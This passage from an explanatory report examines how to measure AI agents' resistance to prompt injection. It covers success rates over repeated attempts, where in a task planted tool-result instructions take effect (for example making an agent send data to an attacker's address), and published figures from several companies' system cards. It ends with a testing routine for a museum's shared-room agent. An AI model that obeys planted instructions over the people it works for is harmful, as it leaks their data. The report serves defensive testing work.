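A test of this kind of control should also examine the information the control relies on, including the requester's identity, the data labels and the list of approved addresses. Testers would not discover that the list is too broad, which was the problem with Claude Cowork, by rewording their attacks.

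### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that all $k$ attempts fail is $(1-p)^k$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$P_k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p = 1/500$, an attacker who makes $k = 500$ attempts has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. The average number of successes is one, but an attacker may have several or none.

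Real attempts may not be independent. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, Gray Swan found that strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent within ten and 63 per cent within 100. The table compares these figures, in per cent, with two calculations.

| Attempts | Reported | If all attempts are independent | If 37 per cent of targets never fail |
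|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 33.6 | 38 | 34 |
| 100 | 63 | 99 | 63 |

The last column assumes that the agent always resists on 37 per cent of targets, and that each attempt on the others succeeds 7.5 per cent of the time. These assumptions fit the reported figures almost exactly. Other mixtures would also fit, so this does not prove that some targets are immune, but it shows how an average can hide large differences between targets. If the museum's payment tool were one of the resistant targets and its email tool were not, every attempt on the payment tool would fail, while at least one of 100 attempts on the email tool would almost certainly succeed. The museum should therefore look at results for each tool and goal separately.

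Differences between settings can be just as large. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attack attempts on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted programming environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning, attacks succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time with one attempt and 78.6 per cent within 200. Additional safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1 per cent. If attempts had been independent, the success rate without those safeguards would have reached 99 per cent after 25 attempts.

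Attempts can also become more effective as attackers learn. In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, successes generally rose in proportion to attempts, but at certain points they came faster against several models, perhaps because participants had found an approach they could reuse. Chance also played a role, since many attacks that had worked once failed when the organisers reran them on the same model. One run per case is therefore not enough to show that the agent is safe in that case.

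### Where hostile content appears in the task

Most benchmarks put the planted text in a fixed place. Rashidi gave an agent 20 tasks and varied the place, planting an instruction in the result of its first, second, third, fourth or fifth tool. An attack counted as successful if the attacker's target, such as an email address, appeared in the inputs of a tool that could act on it. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini, with 20 runs for each position.

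| Position of the planted text | Runs that reached it | Runs that followed it | Attack success rate | Success rate among runs that reached it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 12 | 60% | 67% |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 20% | 57% |
| 3 | 7 | 2 | 10% | 29% |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

As with planted documents in a search, the attack worked only if the agent reached the planted text and then followed it. Success fell by two-thirds between the first and second positions, mainly because the agent often finished before it reached the second tool. When it did read the text there, it followed it almost as often as at the first position. Every task needed at most three tools, so the zeros at positions 4 and 5 are very weak evidence about agents doing longer work.

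Rashidi suggests that harmless results early in a task may also make an agent less likely to follow a planted instruction later, but only seven runs reached each of the second and third positions, too few to establish this. Wen and colleagues' AgentDojo results give the idea some support, since success also fell sharply at later positions in tasks that took four tool calls.

Claude Haiku 4.5 did not follow the planted text at any position. When the text was in the first result, however, it used no tools in 9 of its 20 runs, and so never read the text in those runs; it resisted in the other 11. Rashidi argues that the attack's success rate would move towards the 60 per cent seen with GPT-4o-mini if Haiku had to use tools every time. Nothing in those 11 runs supports that, but they are too few to show that Haiku is immune. Testers should record whether the agent read the hostile content, because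 an agent that does nothing can otherwise look secure.

A defence should cover more than the most dangerous position. In the same study, two-thirds of the successful attacks came from the first tool result, and Rashidi proposes screening that result as a measure that takes few resources. But in tasks that involved reading files, text planted in the second result worked in three cases out of four, which matters here because the museum's agent reads files all day.

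The wording of the injected text also mattered. With the same goals and the text in the first position, four wordings succeeded in anywhere from 5 to 15 of 20 runs. Testing only the least effective wording would have made GPT-4o-mini look much safer than it was.

### Figures in system cards

Developers now publish prompt injection results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. These results are useful for comparing models from the same developer if the test stays the same, but rarely for comparing models from different developers.

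Anthropic published its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports two of its results. No attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and on Gray Swan's more general test, attacks succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time within 15 attempts, down from 5.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI updated its card for GPT-5.6 in August. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives average success rates for indirect attacks of 3.77 per cent on Sol, the largest of the three models, 3.32 on Terra and 2.94 on Luna. Dziemian and colleagues' rerun of contest attacks included Gemini 3 Pro and provides a number for Google that looks comparable.

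| Model | Test | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | Success within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser tasks | Success across 129 scenarios | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect attacks | Average success of attack attempts | 3.77% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Rerun of contest attacks | Share of earlier successful attacks that worked | 16% |

The rates in the table were measured differently, so they don't show that Claude Opus 5 is twice as safe as GPT-5.6 Sol or eight times as safe as Gemini 3 Pro. Anthropic's 2.0 per cent is the rate of success within 15 attempts, while OpenAI's 3.77 per cent is an average over attack attempts. If attempts were independent, OpenAI's figure would correspond to 44 per cent within 15 attempts. But they probably aren't independent, and the two companies used different attacks and tasks, so this conversion would be no fairer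 than the direct comparison. Gemini 3 Pro faced only attacks that had already beaten at least one model, which makes a higher rate likely. Attacks on its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded 45 per cent of the time in the same rerun and 8.5 per cent in the contest itself.

Even figures for one model can use different scales. NeuralTrust, a security company, quotes robustness scores from GPT-5.6 Sol's original June card of 1.000 for connectors and 0.910 for function calls, where higher is better. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* reports a newer figure for Gemini 4 Argon, using a measure called ARR@150.

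OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 per cent of direct attacks written by GPT-Red. Because OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red, this mainly shows that the training worked against that attacker. The failure rate for indirect attacks was about 75 times as high, and these are the greater concern for an agent that reads strangers' documents.

The browser result for Claude Opus 5 is an improvement, but The Decoder's headline overstates the evidence. If 2 per cent of scenarios were vulnerable, a test of 129 scenarios would still find no vulnerable ones about 7 per cent of the time. The result also applies only to browser agents in Anthropic's own software, with its safeguards, and not to the same model in someone else's chat room.

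These figures describe the models of summer 2026. Anthropic released its next top models on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and OpenAI has also released GPT-6. A company choosing a model needs results for the version it will use, and then has to test its own system.

### A testing routine for a shared room

No system card covers the museum's combination of ten people, a shared drive, web pages and an email account. If the museum later adds sub-agents for files and for correspondence, it could test the whole system as follows.

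1. List the outcomes that must never happen, in terms that software can check. Examples are a salary file opened for the wrong person, an email to an unlisted address, and a change to the agent's saved instructions.
2. List every surface through which text can enter. Kim and colleagues include tool descriptions and saved memory as well as documents and web pages. The museum should add room messages, quoted replies and file names.
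3. Test each surface with every forbidden outcome it could plausibly lead to. In the room, send the same request as the owner, an ordinary member, a guest and an outsider whose words a member has quoted. The request should work for people entitled to make it and fail for everyone else.
4. Put the same plain request in a room message and in a document, the comparison missing from *LivePI*.
5. Test each handover. Plant text where only the file agent can read it, then check what the orchestrator assigns and what the correspondence agent sends. Start a new session and check again, in case an agent has saved the instruction.
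6. Run ordinary tasks with each defence on and off. Include documents with legitimate instructions, such as a lender's packing requirements, because a defence that blocks these would make the agent much less useful.
7. Give the system to someone who knows how its defences work and has time to revise failed attacks.

The museum should run steps 3 to 5 on the complete system, because *OMNI-LEAK* showed that adding an orchestrator can make the same model easier or harder to attack. It should use a copy of the system with test accounts and invented data, and check the mail server and file logs instead of relying on the agent's account of what it did. If a tool call goes to human review, the tester should record the reviewer's decision.

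The formula for repeated attempts also shows how many runs are necessary. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure that occurs at rate $p$, testers need

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

independent runs. For a failure that happens 1 per cent of the time, that is 299 runs of one case. Few organisations could do this for every combination with live accounts. They could run most cases with simulated tools, which cost Rashidi less than a tenth of a cent per trial, and save the live system for payments, private files and any case that failed in simulation.

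A test result applies only to the system tested. The museum should repeat the tests when it changes a model, tool, permission or instruction, when a supplier changes a tool description, and when a new member with different permissions joins the room. Each repeat should include attacks that succeeded before, because a new model may bring back an old weakness. The tester should also write new attacks each time, since a system that stops the old ones may have been adjusted specifically to stop them.
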